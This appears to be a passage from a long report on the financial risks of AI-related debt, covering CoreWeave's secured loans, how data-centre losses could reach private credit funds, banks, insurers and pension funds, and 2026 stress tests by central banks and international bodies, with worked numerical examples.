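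Investors still competed to lend to CoreWeave in the first week of December, placing more than $10 billion of orders for a six-year, $4.35 billion loan secured by a Meta contract and the chips that serve it. The demand let the banks cut the interest from 3.25 to 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) ("Orders top $10 billion as CoreWeave completes $4.35 billion loan"), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Including the small discount at which CoreWeave sold the loan, the yield was roughly 7.4%. The company's unsecured 2032 bonds yielded about 16% the same week, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026) ("CoreWeave seeks $4.3 billion loan against Meta GPU leases, yielding 7.6%").

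The March loan, also reportedly for Meta, had cost 2.25 percentage points above its benchmark. The premium on this kind of borrowing had risen by 0.75 points since March, while the spread on CoreWeave's unsecured debt had more than doubled since June. Lenders were still willing to finance chips for Meta through CoreWeave, but each new secured loan leaves less for unsecured bondholders if the company fails, which is one reason for them to keep demanding such high yields.

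## How losses could reach banks and private credit funds

The fourth premise of the warning is that losses on AI debt would spread to the lenders. The Czech economist Dominik Stroukal made this argument in e15 on 14 October 2026, while investors were selling CoreWeave's bonds. He sees the danger in debt, which is financing a growing share of AI investment, and warned that trouble with it could hit banks and credit funds. He considers "classic bubble" too simple a description of the boom because, unlike in the dot-com years, profitable companies with plenty of cash are leading the market.

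Stroukal presents his view partly as a correction to Dalio, who he says warned of extreme valuations and unreasonable profit expectations. Press reports from Singapore put more weight on debt and rising interest rates in Dalio's warning. The two men therefore agree more than Stroukal's column implies, though Stroukal adds a claim about who would lose. He may also have underestimated investment in data centres and chips in 2026, which he put at more than $400 billion. Morgan Stanley expected $700 billion from four companies alone.

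### How a fund shields a bank

Suppose a data centre costs 100. Its owners put in 20 and a private credit fund lends the other 80. The fund raised 40 of that from its own investors and borrowed 40 from a bank, which has first claim on whatever the fund recovers. The project then fails, and the fund sells the data centre at its market value.

| Value of the project | Owners lose (of 20) | Fund's investors lose (of 40) | Bank loses (of 40) |
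|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 |

If the project is worth 50, the fund repays the bank its 40 and has 10 left, so its investors lose 30 of their 40. The bank loses nothing, although the project has lost half its value. If the project is worth 30, the investors lose everything and the bank loses 10. If the bank had lent the whole 80 itself, it would have lost 30 in the first case and 50 in the second.

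A real fund makes many loans, and the bank usually has a claim on all of them together. Suppose the fund has made ten loans like this one, using 400 from the bank and 400 from investors. If one project's value falls to 30, the fund loses 50. Its investors absorb the whole loss, an eighth of their money. The bank loses money only if the fund recovers less than 400 in total from the ten projects, as it would if each fell to 30.

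Such a bank therefore faces little risk from the failure of one developer. The danger is a slump that hits most of the fund's borrowers at once, and its likelihood depends on what else the fund owns. The BIS estimated that AI companies account for nearly 8% of private credit funds' lending. If those loans did as badly as the one on the project worth 30, a fund with average holdings would lose about 5% of its assets. If half the fund's money came from a bank, the fund's investors would lose 10% of theirs and the bank would still be repaid in full. A fund that lends only to data centres would have no other loans to limit its losses.

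### Loans that banks make themselves

Banks also lend to the AI industry directly. The largest American bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in financing the buildout, according to the Federal Reserve report described by EconoTimes. The Fed also called the banking system sound and resilient in that report.

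That figure gives little idea of how much the banks could lose, because it combines loans to companies as strong as Microsoft with loans to developers that have a single unfinished building. Loans to utilities carry a different risk, because regulators often let utilities recover the cost of new power lines from all their customers, including households. Bank exposures also commonly include credit that borrowers have arranged but not yet used.

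A 10% loss on the whole $1 trillion would be $100 billion. Insured American banks earned about $268 billion in 2024, so the industry could cover such a loss with four or five months' profits. A bank with unusually large loans to weak developers might have more trouble covering its losses.

European banks seem less exposed. In the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić wrote that banks might not have material exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, but that losses could still reach them through their strong links with other financial companies.

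### Construction loans that banks meant to sell

A bank that arranges a large construction loan usually promises the developer the full sum, collects a fee and then sells most of the loan to other banks and funds. If buyers lose interest before the sale, the bank still has to provide the money and ends up holding far more of the loan than it planned.

This appears to have happened with $38 billion of construction loans for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle will lease. Banks had been unable to pass the loans on for more than six months, according to SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026), an AI-written news digest. It names JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese banks SMBC and MUFG among those trying to reduce their risk on data-centre loans, and reports that some lenders were selling at a discount. The digest's news may be months old,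 because it puts the price of a swap on Oracle at 151 basis points, less than half its level in mid-October. The banks may have sold some of the loans since.

When a bank sells a loan at a discount, the loss can easily exceed its fee. The $18 billion of loans tied to Oracle's New Mexico campus traded at around 90 cents on the dollar. If the banks had to sell the entire $38 billion at that price, they would lose $3.8 billion. That would embarrass the lenders but hardly threaten them, since the group includes JPMorgan, which alone earns more than $50 billion a year.

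The larger effect would be on new lending. Banks limit how much they lend to any one industry or tenant, and unsold loans count toward the limit. A bank that has reached its limit must turn away new developers, so lending can stall across the market even if every existing borrower is paying on time.

Buyers have become choosier about unfinished buildings in particular. James Martin, senior US credit strategist at SMBC, said in October that investors would still finance projects further from completion but wanted more compensation. "There is still a price," he said, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). SMBC is one of the banks trying to sell such loans, so he has a reason to sound confident.

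### Credit lines to private credit funds

A private credit fund can borrow from a bank by pledging its investors' promises to contribute money or, as in the example above, the loans it has already made. It can also arrange a credit line to draw on when it needs cash.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, tried to measure bank lending to private credit funds in its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026). Authorities could identify around $220 billion of credit lines, including amounts the funds had not yet drawn. Commercial data suggested the total might be more than twice as high. Either figure is small next to banks' assets and capital.

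Disclosures by individual banks make the higher estimate easier to believe. Barclays, Deutsche Bank and BNP Paribas each reported exposures of roughly $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Particle News' *FSB warns private credits bank links threaten stability calls for tighter oversight*. Together they would account for between a quarter and two-fifths of the FSB's $220 billion, which seems too much for three European banks when the United States has by far the largest market. However, the banks may be counting more kinds of loan than the FSB does.

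The FSB's estimate of private credit may leave out some of the AI lending that matters most here, because of how its report defines the market. The report counts direct lending by non-banks to medium-sized companies, and estimates the total at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. A loan of several billion dollars to a vehicle that owns one data centre doesn't fit that definition well. The BIS figures put AI loans at $200 billion, just under 8% of private credit, which implies a market of at least $2.5 trillion.

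The amount that funds owe banks could also grow quickly in a crisis. Many funds have promised to lend their own borrowers money on demand. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that if credit tightened, companies could draw that money just when the funds were short of cash. The funds would then draw on their own credit lines from banks, and mallowstreet's *FSB warns of 'difficult to detect' risks in private credit* describes pressure moving from companies to banks in this way. If funds had used $4 billion of a bank's $10 billion in credit lines, the bank could have to lend them another $6 billion during the crisis.

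Banks met similar demands in March 2020, when American companies drew hundreds of billions of dollars from their credit lines within weeks. That episode is only partly reassuring, because deposits were pouring into the banks at the time and the Federal Reserve was supporting markets on a huge scale.

### Paying investors to take the first losses

A bank that can't sell its loans, or doesn't want to, can use a synthetic risk transfer, in which it keeps the loans and pays investors a regular fee to cover the first losses on them. The bank can then usually hold less capital against the loans.

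Suppose a bank has a $1 billion pool of loans and investors deposit $100 million to cover losses up to 10% of the pool. The bank pays them 10% of that deposit, or $10 million, each year. If the loans lose $60 million, the investors bear all of it. If the loans lose $150 million, the investors lose their $100 million and the bank loses $50 million.

These transfers work best for pools of many small loans, whose losses are fairly predictable. A pool of data-centre loans is likely to contain a few very large ones. If it consists of ten loans of $100 million each, a single loan that loses half its value uses up half of the protection. A second loss of that size would use up the rest, and the bank would bear any further losses.

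The transfers can also send risk back to the banks. Investors in them often borrow part of the money they put up, and the lender may be another bank. The protection can also expire before the loans do. If investors refused to renew it in a slump, the bank would need more capital when it was expensive to raise. A separate part of the ECB's November review covers banks' reliance on the sellers of this protection.

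The transfers move the loss on a data centre to investors who have agreed to bear it, but they don't reduce it. The banks are safer as a result, as long as those investors used mostly their own money.

### Insurers and pension funds

Investors other than banks hold most of the riskier portions of data-centre debt. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed found these portions at high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles. A business development company is an American fund that lends mainly to smaller businesses and can sell its shares to the public.

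Life insurers are well suited to holding long-term loans. A company that has promised a customer a pension in 2045 does not need its money back next year, so it can accept a higher yield in exchange for holding an investment that is hard to sell. Its customers usually pay a penalty for cancelling early, so a sudden rush of withdrawals is less likely than at a bank.

Losses can still endanger insurers because their capital is small relative to what they owe customers. Insurers backed by private equity tend to take more risk. They held around 27% of their portfolios in structured securities (bonds repaid from pools of loans or other assets) at the end of 2024, compared with about 12% at other large insurers, according to The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across 2t private credit market*.

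The difference affects how much capital an insurer would lose in a slump. If an insurer has $100 of assets and $10 of capital, and its structured securities lose a fifth of their value, it loses $5.40, more than half its capital, when those securities make up 27% of its portfolio, and $2.40 when they make up 12%. Only some of these securities are linked to AI, so an AI slump alone would probably cause much smaller losses.

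Some of these insurers buy securities managed by the same private equity firm that owns them. Apollo, for example, lends through its credit funds and also owns Athene, a large seller of annuities. Such a firm earns fees for making loans and controls a buyer for them. The insurer may also rely on a private credit rating from a little-known agency to satisfy its regulator. Apollo and its rivals reply that owning an insurer gives them a strong reason to make good loans, since they would bear the losses as shareholders.

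Pension funds can also spread losses by selling other assets. Investors in a traditional private credit fund promise a sum at the start, and the manager calls for the money as needed. The FSB noted that if several managers called for money during a slump, a pension fund might have to sell shares or government bonds to pay them. Those sales would lower the value of investments held by people who had never lent to an AI company. Vamvakidis and Wu add that pension funds and insurers increasingly use the same asset managers, so they may all try to sell at once.

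A limited version of this happened in Britain in September 2022. Pension funds had used derivatives and borrowed money to match their long-term promises, and a jump in government bond yields forced them to find cash quickly. They sold government bonds, which pushed yields up further until the Bank of England began buying them. Dalio expects a similar jump in yields, though data centre loans played no part in the British episode.

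### Investors who asked for their money back

Private credit funds came under strain in 2026, well before the fall in AI bonds. These funds traditionally lock up investors' money for years, but many newer funds for wealthy individuals offer to buy back shares every quarter, usually up to 5% of the total. Individuals now hold about 13% of private credit assets, according to Particle News' account of the FSB report.

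In the first quarter of 2026, withdrawals from business development companies of this kind exceeded new investment for the first time, according to CRE Daily's *Private Credit Redemptions Test CRE Lending Stability*. By early May, KKR, Apollo, BlackRock and Blue Owl had all restricted withdrawals. Blackstone limited withdrawals from its flagship credit fund in June after requests rose again, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Blackstone private credit fund caps withdrawals as redemption requests surge* (2026).

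Later that month, investors in a $26 billion Apollo fund asked to withdraw $2.4 billion, or 17% of its shares. *Apollo throttles withdrawals from $26B private credit fund after exit requests rise* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the fund would limit payments. The figures imply that all the fund's shares were worth about $14 billion. If $26 billion was the value of everything the fund owned, it had borrowed nearly half of that, which is close to the half-and-half split in the data-centre example.

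At the usual 5% limit, the fund would pay out about $700 million, or 29 cents for each dollar investors requested. Investors who expect this may request more than they want in the hope of receiving enough. The 17% therefore probably overstates how many people wanted to leave, although many investors were clearly worried.

A withdrawal limit protects a fund from having to sell its loans cheaply, but even the permitted withdrawals can weaken it. If the Apollo fund bought back 5% of its shares every quarter for a year, attracted no new money and borrowed the full amount, its debt would rise from 46% to 56% of its assets. That would leave less of investors' money to absorb losses before they reached the banks that lend to the fund. The fund could instead use repayments from its borrowers, but then it would have less to lend.

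In the spring, Federal Reserve officials called the risks from further withdrawals from private credit funds "limited and manageable", though they noted that riskier borrowers might find it harder to get credit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Sees Private Credit Redemptions as ‘Manageable’ Risks* (2026). Half a year later, the funds were still limiting withdrawals, more money was leaving them than coming in, and the prices of business development companies had fallen, 樊 reported from the Fed's November assessment. No fund had set off a wider crisis in the meantime, which fits the Fed's view so far.

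### Defaults and doubtful valuations

The condition of the loans is harder to judge. Private credit funds' official default rates were low in the spring of 2026, but Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks’ Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026) reported that broader measures were rising. These include distressed exchanges, in which a lender accepts worse terms because the borrower would probably default otherwise. The lender takes a loss, but default rates that count only missed payments exclude it.

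More borrowers were also paying interest "in kind", adding it to the loan instead of paying cash. A company that owes $100 million at 11% and pays nothing for two years then owes $123 million. It has not defaulted, and its lender may have reported the unpaid interest as income. Paying in kind can be sensible for a growing company that has yet to complete its first data centre. When an established company suddenly starts doing it, the cause is more likely to be a shortage of cash.

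Funds also value most of their loans themselves, and less often than a market would. If a fund values its shares at $100 when its loans support only $90, investors who leave at $100 receive $10 too much per share, at the expense of those who stay. Anyone who suspects this has a reason to leave early, even if they don't need the money. Withdrawal limits slow these exits, but the incentive remains until the fund writes its loans down to what they are worth.

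The same delay makes write-downs a poor warning sign. A listed business development company's share price can drop weeks before its managers lower the value of any loan. The price may also drop because investors are frightened or because yields elsewhere have risen, so a fall doesn't prove that the managers have overvalued the loans.

### How much of the strain came from AI

Loans to data centres seem to have caused very little of the withdrawal problem, given the timing. Funds were already restricting withdrawals in the spring, but lenders were still competing for data-centre debt in June, when Applied Digital could borrow at 7%. AI bonds did not fall sharply until October.

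Investors were more worried about loans to software companies. Private credit funds had lent heavily to these businesses because customers renewed their subscriptions year after year. If AI tools work well enough that customers can write their own software or do without it, subscription income could fall and the funds could lose money.

McMenamin (2026), in *The markets are consistently mispricing private credit risk*, argued that investors had failed to distinguish funds that back threatened software companies from funds whose collateral includes the hardware of leading AI companies. This distinction explains the events of early 2026 well, but it is a less convincing guide to which loans are safe. A lender can seize chips, unlike a software company's lost customers, but the chips may be nearly worthless within several years.

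A fund that lends to both software companies and data centres has some protection, because AI's success would hurt the software companies and its failure would hurt the data centres. The protection would be incomplete, since software companies that had already lost customers to AI might never win them back, even if AI failed. A jump in interest rates would also hurt both groups, because many of these borrowers have floating-rate loans.

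CoreWeave's troubles in October were a more direct test of AI lending. The company had about $50 billion of debt, and Reuters considered it one of the largest borrowers linking private credit to the buildout, according to Slashdot. But the bonds that fell were unsecured and publicly traded. Private lenders more often hold loans secured by chips and customer contracts, and in December investors were still placing large orders for CoreWeave's newest loan of that kind. Private credit funds had therefore suffered only modest visible harm from AI hardware by then, although most of their loans had no public price.

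That could change as they lend more. The investment firm Carlyle estimates that private credit could finance roughly $1 trillion of the buildout, which is at least half of the FSB's estimate of the entire private credit market at the end of 2024. Carlyle, which manages credit funds itself, recommends that lenders limit AI's share of their portfolios "before the buildout accelerates further, not after", to avoid repeating what happened with software.

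### Why the losses might stop with investors

A bank's depositors have several layers of protection if a data centre fails. In the data-centre example, the project had to lose more than 60% of its value before the bank lost anything. Banks also have far more capital than they did before 2008. According to 樊, American banks' capital ratios were close to record highs in November 2026. The ECB also considers European banks' reserves ample.

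Most private credit funds can also wait out a panic rather than sell a data centre during it, because their investors can't withdraw early. If demand for computing recovered after two years, a fund that held on to its investments might get most of its money back. It would be much better placed than the investment banks of 2008, which relied on very short-term loans.

These protections make a repeat of 2008 unlikely if the trouble stays within AI. A diversified fund could lose all of its AI loans without costing its bank anything, and even the full $1 trillion of bank exposure that the Fed reports would have to perform very badly to threaten the system.

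Rising interest rates would weaken some of the protection, though. Banks own large amounts of fixed-rate bonds and mortgages, and 樊 reported that their unrealised losses on these remained large and sensitive to long-term rates. For example, if each one-point rise in yields cut the value of a bank's bonds by 5%, a bank with $100 billion of bonds would lose $5 billion from a one-point rise. The loss may never appear in its headline capital ratio, but the bank has to record it if depositors leave and it is forced to sell the bonds. Silicon Valley Bank failed this way in March 2023.

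If Dalio is right about rates, banks might therefore face losses on AI loans and otherwise safe government bonds at the same time. But they weren't short of deposits in late 2026. The pressure on deposits was well below its 2022 peak, according to the same account of the Fed's report.

### Exposures that nobody can add up

The protections are hard to rely on without knowing who has lent to whom. The FSB found that some banks struggle to add up their exposures or test how they would hold up in a crisis, especially where private credit funds are involved. American Banker's *Private credit opacity poses risk to financial system* quotes the FSB as describing a "web of interlinkages" that makes it difficult for banks to manage their risks.

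A lender in the data-centre example could misjudge its risk if the fund's investors had also borrowed. Suppose they had borrowed 20 of their 40 from a second bank, with their stake in the fund as the only security. The fund's own accounts would not show this loan. If the project is worth 50, the fund repays the first bank in full and its investors receive 10. They owe 20, so the second bank loses 10. If the same bank had made both loans, it would lose 10 even though it thought the project's value could fall to 40 without causing it a loss.

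A bank may also lend to Oracle, to one of Oracle's developers and to a fund that owns the developer's debt, and record the loans in three separate categories even though all three depend partly on OpenAI. Chipmakers create a similar link when they guarantee the resale value of chips that their customers have pledged to lenders. The guarantee gives each lender more protection, but lenders to many neoclouds may end up relying on the same guarantor.

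Bankruptcies in 2025 reminded lenders how little they can know about a borrower. Tricolor, an American car dealer and subprime lender, collapsed that September, and prosecutors later accused its executives of pledging the same car loans to more than one lender. JPMorgan lost about $170 million. A data centre is much harder to pledge twice than a car loan, because lenders normally register their claims on land and can inspect the building. Chips are easier to move than buildings, though lenders can check their serial numbers and monitor the customers' payments.

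Uncertainty about who holds the losses can do damage even if the losses turn out to be small. Fed governor Michael Barr warned in November that opaque financing can worsen a sell-off because "it is hard to know where risk resides", as Lichtenberg reported. An investor who can't tell which insurer or fund holds the bad loans may withdraw from all of them. Vamvakidis and Wu want regulators to act before that happens, partly by limiting the concentration of banks' lending to AI and private credit and by requiring more capital against it.

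Whether the fourth premise is true depends partly on what "reach" means. Private credit funds that specialise in data centres could clearly suffer heavy losses, as could the insurers and individuals who own the riskiest debt. For losses to bring down a major bank, several things would have to go wrong together, such as a collapse in chip values, a wider recession and a jump in yields.

Banks and funds could also hurt the AI industry by lending less, long before they were in danger themselves. A fund that is paying out withdrawals has less to lend, and a bank that has reached its limit on lending to Oracle has to refuse the next Oracle loan. Developers who can't replace their construction loans may then have to sell finished data centres, most likely to hyperscalers, which have the cash and could buy them for less than they cost to build.

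## What financial authorities estimate a downturn would do

Central banks and international institutions have tried to estimate the damage from an AI downturn, mostly with stress tests. In a stress test, an authority assumes a shock, such as a deep recession, and calculates the effect on the finances of banks or other companies. The results below show how many companies or banks would get into trouble, or how much capital banks would lose, but none covers total losses on AI debt.

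### The IMF's test of global banks

The IMF's Global Financial Stability Report, published on 13 October 2026, six days after Dalio spoke in Singapore, lists three main risks: a market correction led by AI, a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. Vamvakidis and Wu, who summarised the report for the IMF, link the first two because higher yields could lower the value of both AI shares and the bonds that investors pledge as collateral. Share prices were still strong at the time, which Vamvakidis attributed to solid earnings and optimism about AI. He warned that such "resilience is not necessarily safety", according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* (2026).

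In the IMF's adverse scenario, banks that own 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. Those banks would not necessarily fail. For example, a bank that has $12 billion of capital and must hold at least $9 billion would have $8 billion left after a $4 billion loss. It could still repay its depositors, but it would have to raise capital, stop paying dividends or lend less.

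The 22% figure is for a general downturn, so it is a poor guide to the effect of an AI bust alone. Vamvakidis and Wu don't say how much of the increase came from weaker banks and how much from a harsher scenario. They note that the vulnerable banks' links with funds and insurers are deepening, which makes these banks a likely route for losses on private credit.

Bank tests like this one start from losses on loans. In its April stability report, the IMF (2026) also examined a stylised scenario covering the hyperscalers' balance sheets and the risk that their equipment becomes obsolete. Losses from obsolete chips would fall on the companies' shareholders before reaching any bank.

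### Singapore's test of an AI downturn

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the most specific test two weeks before Dalio's warning. MAS estimated that a severe AI downturn would put about 32% of Singapore-listed companies "at risk", and that these companies would account for about 16% of corporate debt, according to *One-third of Singapore-listed firms at risk in severe AI downturn* (Tan, 2026).

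MAS assumed that companies' revenue fell by as much as 30% while interest rates rose by up to 400 basis points. The size of the shock depended on each company's exposure to the AI supply chain. MAS considered a company at risk if it met either of two conditions:

- Its interest coverage ratio, usually operating profit divided by interest, was below one.
- It was losing cash and had too little in reserve to cover six months of the shortfall.

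An example shows why it matters that MAS applied both shocks. A company has revenue of 100, fixed costs of 28 and other costs equal to 60% of revenue. It owes 80 at a floating interest rate, currently 5%.

| Shock | Operating profit | Interest | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Revenue falls 15% | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Rates rise 4 points | 12 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| Both | 6 | 7.2 | 0.8 |

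The company could survive either shock alone, but both together would put it at risk. A company with fixed-rate debt would be safer, at least until it had to refinance.

The companies at risk make up 32% of the total but owe only 16% of the debt, so the headline figure of a third sounds worse than it is. On average, each owes about 40% as much as one of the other companies. Many are small, with thin profit margins and little cash. The 32% also appears to include companies that were at risk before any shock, because Tan describes an "increase" concentrated among companies with heavy debts, expensive equipment, or a reliance on short-term loans to pay for day-to-day operations.

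MAS also tested banks and households, and found that Singapore's banks had enough capital to withstand an AI-led global downturn combined with tensions in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's central bank flags AI investment pullback as key financial stability risk* (2026). Most households could keep up with their debts, though a small share might run short of cash.

A third of companies could be at risk while the banks remain safe, because most companies at risk would not default and lenders recover part of what they are owed. If a quarter of the debt at risk defaulted and lenders recovered 40% of it, they would lose 2.4% of all corporate debt (16% × 25% × 60%). A bank whose corporate loans were five times its capital would lose about an eighth of that capital.

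The test covers companies listed in Singapore, many of which supply the AI industry or depend on its customers. It helps in judging how an American slump would affect Asian suppliers, but leaves out the hyperscalers and neoclouds whose borrowing worries Dalio.

### The Federal Reserve's test of American banks

In the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, large American banks' capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points in a hypothetical downturn but stayed above the minimum, according to The Business Times' *Large US banks can weather hypothetical downturn, several raise dividends* (2026). That drop is equivalent to $1.6 billion of capital for every $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

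This was a test of a broad recession, which in some ways is harsher than an AI bust because it also includes losses on mortgages, credit cards and offices. In a separate exercise in 2025, the Fed assumed heavy losses and demands for cash at private credit funds and other non-banks. It found that large banks could cope, but that was before most of the 2026 borrowing.

The Fed also asks investors, bankers and academics which risks worry them. In the survey for its November 2026 stability report, they mentioned AI most often, 樊 reported. Their concerns about AI included high share prices, AI-driven cyberattacks and complicated financing. However, they thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the worst consequences. AI and higher long-term rates were among the risks whose mentions had risen most since the spring, so many of the Fed's contacts had noticed the same two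 dangers as Dalio.

### The ECB's private credit simulation

The European Central Bank simulated a "severe shock" to global private credit markets in a study for its May 2026 stability review. Euro-area institutions would suffer only "limited" direct losses, but the wider effects would be larger, particularly for insurers and pension funds, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. These investors also own shares, high-yield bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies, all of which would lose value if the shock spread.

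For example, suppose an insurer has €1 billion in private credit and €20 billion in those other investments. If private credit loses 20% of its value, the insurer loses €200 million. If the shock also lowers the value of the other investments by 10%, the insurer loses another €2 billion. An estimate that covered only private credit would miss most of the €2.2 billion loss.

By November, the ECB was warning that a "shift in the AI narrative" could cause prices to fall abruptly, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). It also expected long-term government yields, already at their highest in two decades, to rise further in the coming years. The ECB added that circular financing makes true demand for AI hard to gauge, which also makes it hard to choose a realistic fall in revenue for a stress test.

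### The BIS model and the FSB's warning

BIS economists looked at why AI companies might invest too much. Fortune (2026) reported that they used contest theory, which studies rivals who spend money to win a prize. As competition pushes investment up, the industry's total payoff after costs shrinks and could turn negative in adverse scenarios.

A textbook contest shows how this can happen. Suppose n identical companies compete for a prize worth V, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If each spends the amount that is best for itself, then

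spending per company = V × (n − 1)/n²

With a prize of $1 trillion, two companies would spend $250 billion each, leaving the industry a surplus of $500 billion. Five companies would spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion in total, leaving only $200 billion. If the prize then turned out to be worth $700 billion, the five companies would together lose $100 billion, even though each had chosen sensibly given what it expected. Dalio gave a similar explanation in June for why sensible companies overspend.

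This simple contest model includes no lenders, so it can help explain overinvestment but can't be used to estimate bad loans. However, the BIS warned that disappointing returns could cause financing to dry up and lead to a "protracted investment bust". The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) reported that the BIS considered disruption comparable to 2008 possible.

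That is much more alarming than the BIS bulletin from January, in which Aldasoro and colleagues described the risks to financial stability as "moderate". The two views are compatible if a bust is unlikely but would do great damage. AI companies had also borrowed heavily since then. Aldasoro and colleagues had already noted that share prices reflected far more optimism about AI than debt markets did, so one of the two markets was probably wrong.

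The FSB warned in May that a sharp fall in AI valuations, or a shortage of electricity for data centres, could cause large losses on private credit. AI accounted for more than a third of private credit deals in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Global finance watchdog warns over private credit industry fuelling AI boom* (2026), although the BIS put its share of outstanding loans at less than 8%. If AI keeps this share of new lending, loss estimates based on private credit funds' current loans will soon be too low.

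### The Bank of England's unfinished work

The Bank of England is stress testing private markets, with 46 firms taking part. It expects to publish the final report in 2027, according to The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank was also considering a test of how AI affects the financial sector.

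The Bank of England said in its November 2026 stability report that several problems were more likely to occur at once because AI financing was tying more of the financial system together and higher interest rates were weakening households and governments. It also thought that AI investment might be pushing up real interest rates by adding to the demand for capital. But trouble in one market had so far done little harm to others, and Britain's financial system had held up well.

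The Bank of England expected the hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Investors could lose only a fraction of that amount unless the strongest technology companies collapsed.

### How the results compare

| Authority and date | Assumed shock | Who is covered | Result | Main gap |
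|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2026 | General adverse scenario | Banks worldwide | Banks with 22% of assets fall short of capital requirements | Not specific to AI |
| MAS, September 2026 | Revenue down by up to 30%, rates up by up to 4 points | Companies listed in Singapore | 32% at risk, with 16% of corporate debt | Hyperscalers and neoclouds |
| MAS, September 2026 | AI-led global downturn and Middle East tensions | Singapore's banks | Enough capital | Lenders elsewhere |
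| Federal Reserve, June 2026 | General downturn | Large American banks | Capital ratio falls by 1.6 points | Funds and insurers |
| ECB, May 2026 | Severe private credit shock | Euro-area financial institutions | Limited direct losses, larger spillovers | Lenders outside the euro area |
| BIS, June 2026 | Competition drives up investment | The AI industry | Industry surplus could turn negative | Losses on particular loans |
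| Bank of England, due 2027 | Private markets shock | 46 firms | Final report pending | Not focused on AI |

Much of the variation in these estimates comes from what each authority measured. In a scenario that puts a third of companies at risk, their banks may lose only an eighth of their capital, as in the Singapore example, without any bank necessarily falling below its minimum. The authorities also tested different groups. Singapore's listed companies include many small businesses, whereas the Fed tests only the largest American banks, which must hold a lot of capital partly because they face such tests every year.

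### Falling revenue and rising rates together

The MAS company test is the only one in the table that clearly combines falling AI revenue with rising interest rates, the combination Dalio describes. But MAS assumed both would happen, so it did not test Dalio's claim that higher rates would end the boom.

Stress tests for banks more often combine a recession with falling government yields, because central banks usually cut rates in a slump. Falling yields raise the value of the banks' bonds. If yields fell by one percentage point, the bank in the earlier example would gain $5 billion on its $100 billion of bonds, which could offset losses on loans. A one-point rise would instead cost it $5 billion, leaving it $10 billion worse off than if yields had fallen in the same recession.

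Recent experience makes it less safe to assume that yields would fall. The IMF found in April 2026 that shares and long-term government bonds had fallen together in the United States, Japan, Britain and the euro area. It took this as evidence that the bonds were losing their role as a safe haven, and linked the change to more frequent supply shocks since the pandemic, such as the jump in energy prices.

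Some earlier tests did assume rising rates. In 2025 the Bank of England tested Britain's largest lenders against a deep global recession in which its policy rate rose to 8%, and they all passed. In 2023 the IMF tested banks around the world against a recession with high inflation and even higher interest rates, and found that banks holding more than a third of global bank assets would become weak. Both tests suggest that the direction of interest rates matters at least as much to banks as AI losses, although neither test included a collapse in the value of AI chips or defaults by neoclouds.

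### Consequences without probabilities

A stress test can show what would happen after a given shock, but it provides no evidence of how likely that shock is. To get an expected loss, an investor or regulator needs both numbers:

expected loss = chance of the scenario × loss if it happens

Stress test results don't depend on how likely the scenario is. A scenario that would cost lenders $100 billion gives the same result at a 5% chance as at a 40% chance, even though the expected loss rises from $5 billion to $40 billion. MAS's 32% figure is therefore compatible with both Dalio's view that the bubble is close to bursting and the view that it will never burst.

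Historical studies can help estimate the probability of a crisis. Greenwood and colleagues found a 40% crisis rate after national booms in business debt and share prices, but that rate does not correspond to a loss of any particular size.

The authority also has to choose how severe to make the shock. Revenue at a neocloud with a few large customers could easily fall by more than 30% if one of them left, but rates might rise by much less than four points, as Treasury yields did in 2026.

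### Proposed remedies and the objections to them

Vamvakidis and Wu want caps on banks' lending to AI and private credit, and higher capital requirements for that lending. They also want governments to bring their debts under control and financial companies to strengthen their cyber defences.

Higher capital requirements would make AI loans slightly more expensive. Suppose a bank must fund 15% of a $1 billion loan with its own capital instead of 10%. If shareholders expect a 12% return and deposits cost 4%, replacing $50 million of deposits with capital costs the bank an extra $4 million a year, equivalent to 0.4 percentage points on the loan's interest rate. The increase might stop a few marginal projects, but it is far smaller than the rise in CoreWeave's borrowing costs in October.

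A stronger objection is that borrowers could go to private credit funds, which don't have to meet banks' capital requirements. If those funds borrowed from banks, some of the risk would return to the banks in a less visible form, although the funds' investors would take the first losses. The IMF's proposal would close part of this gap by covering banks' lending to private credit as well as to AI, but insurers and pension funds could still provide the money.

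Regulators would also have to decide what counts as AI debt. A cap that treated a Microsoft bond like a construction loan to a small developer would discourage some of the safest lending. Limiting only loans to unfinished data centres, or to projects that depend on one tenant, would target the risk more closely but would be easier to avoid.

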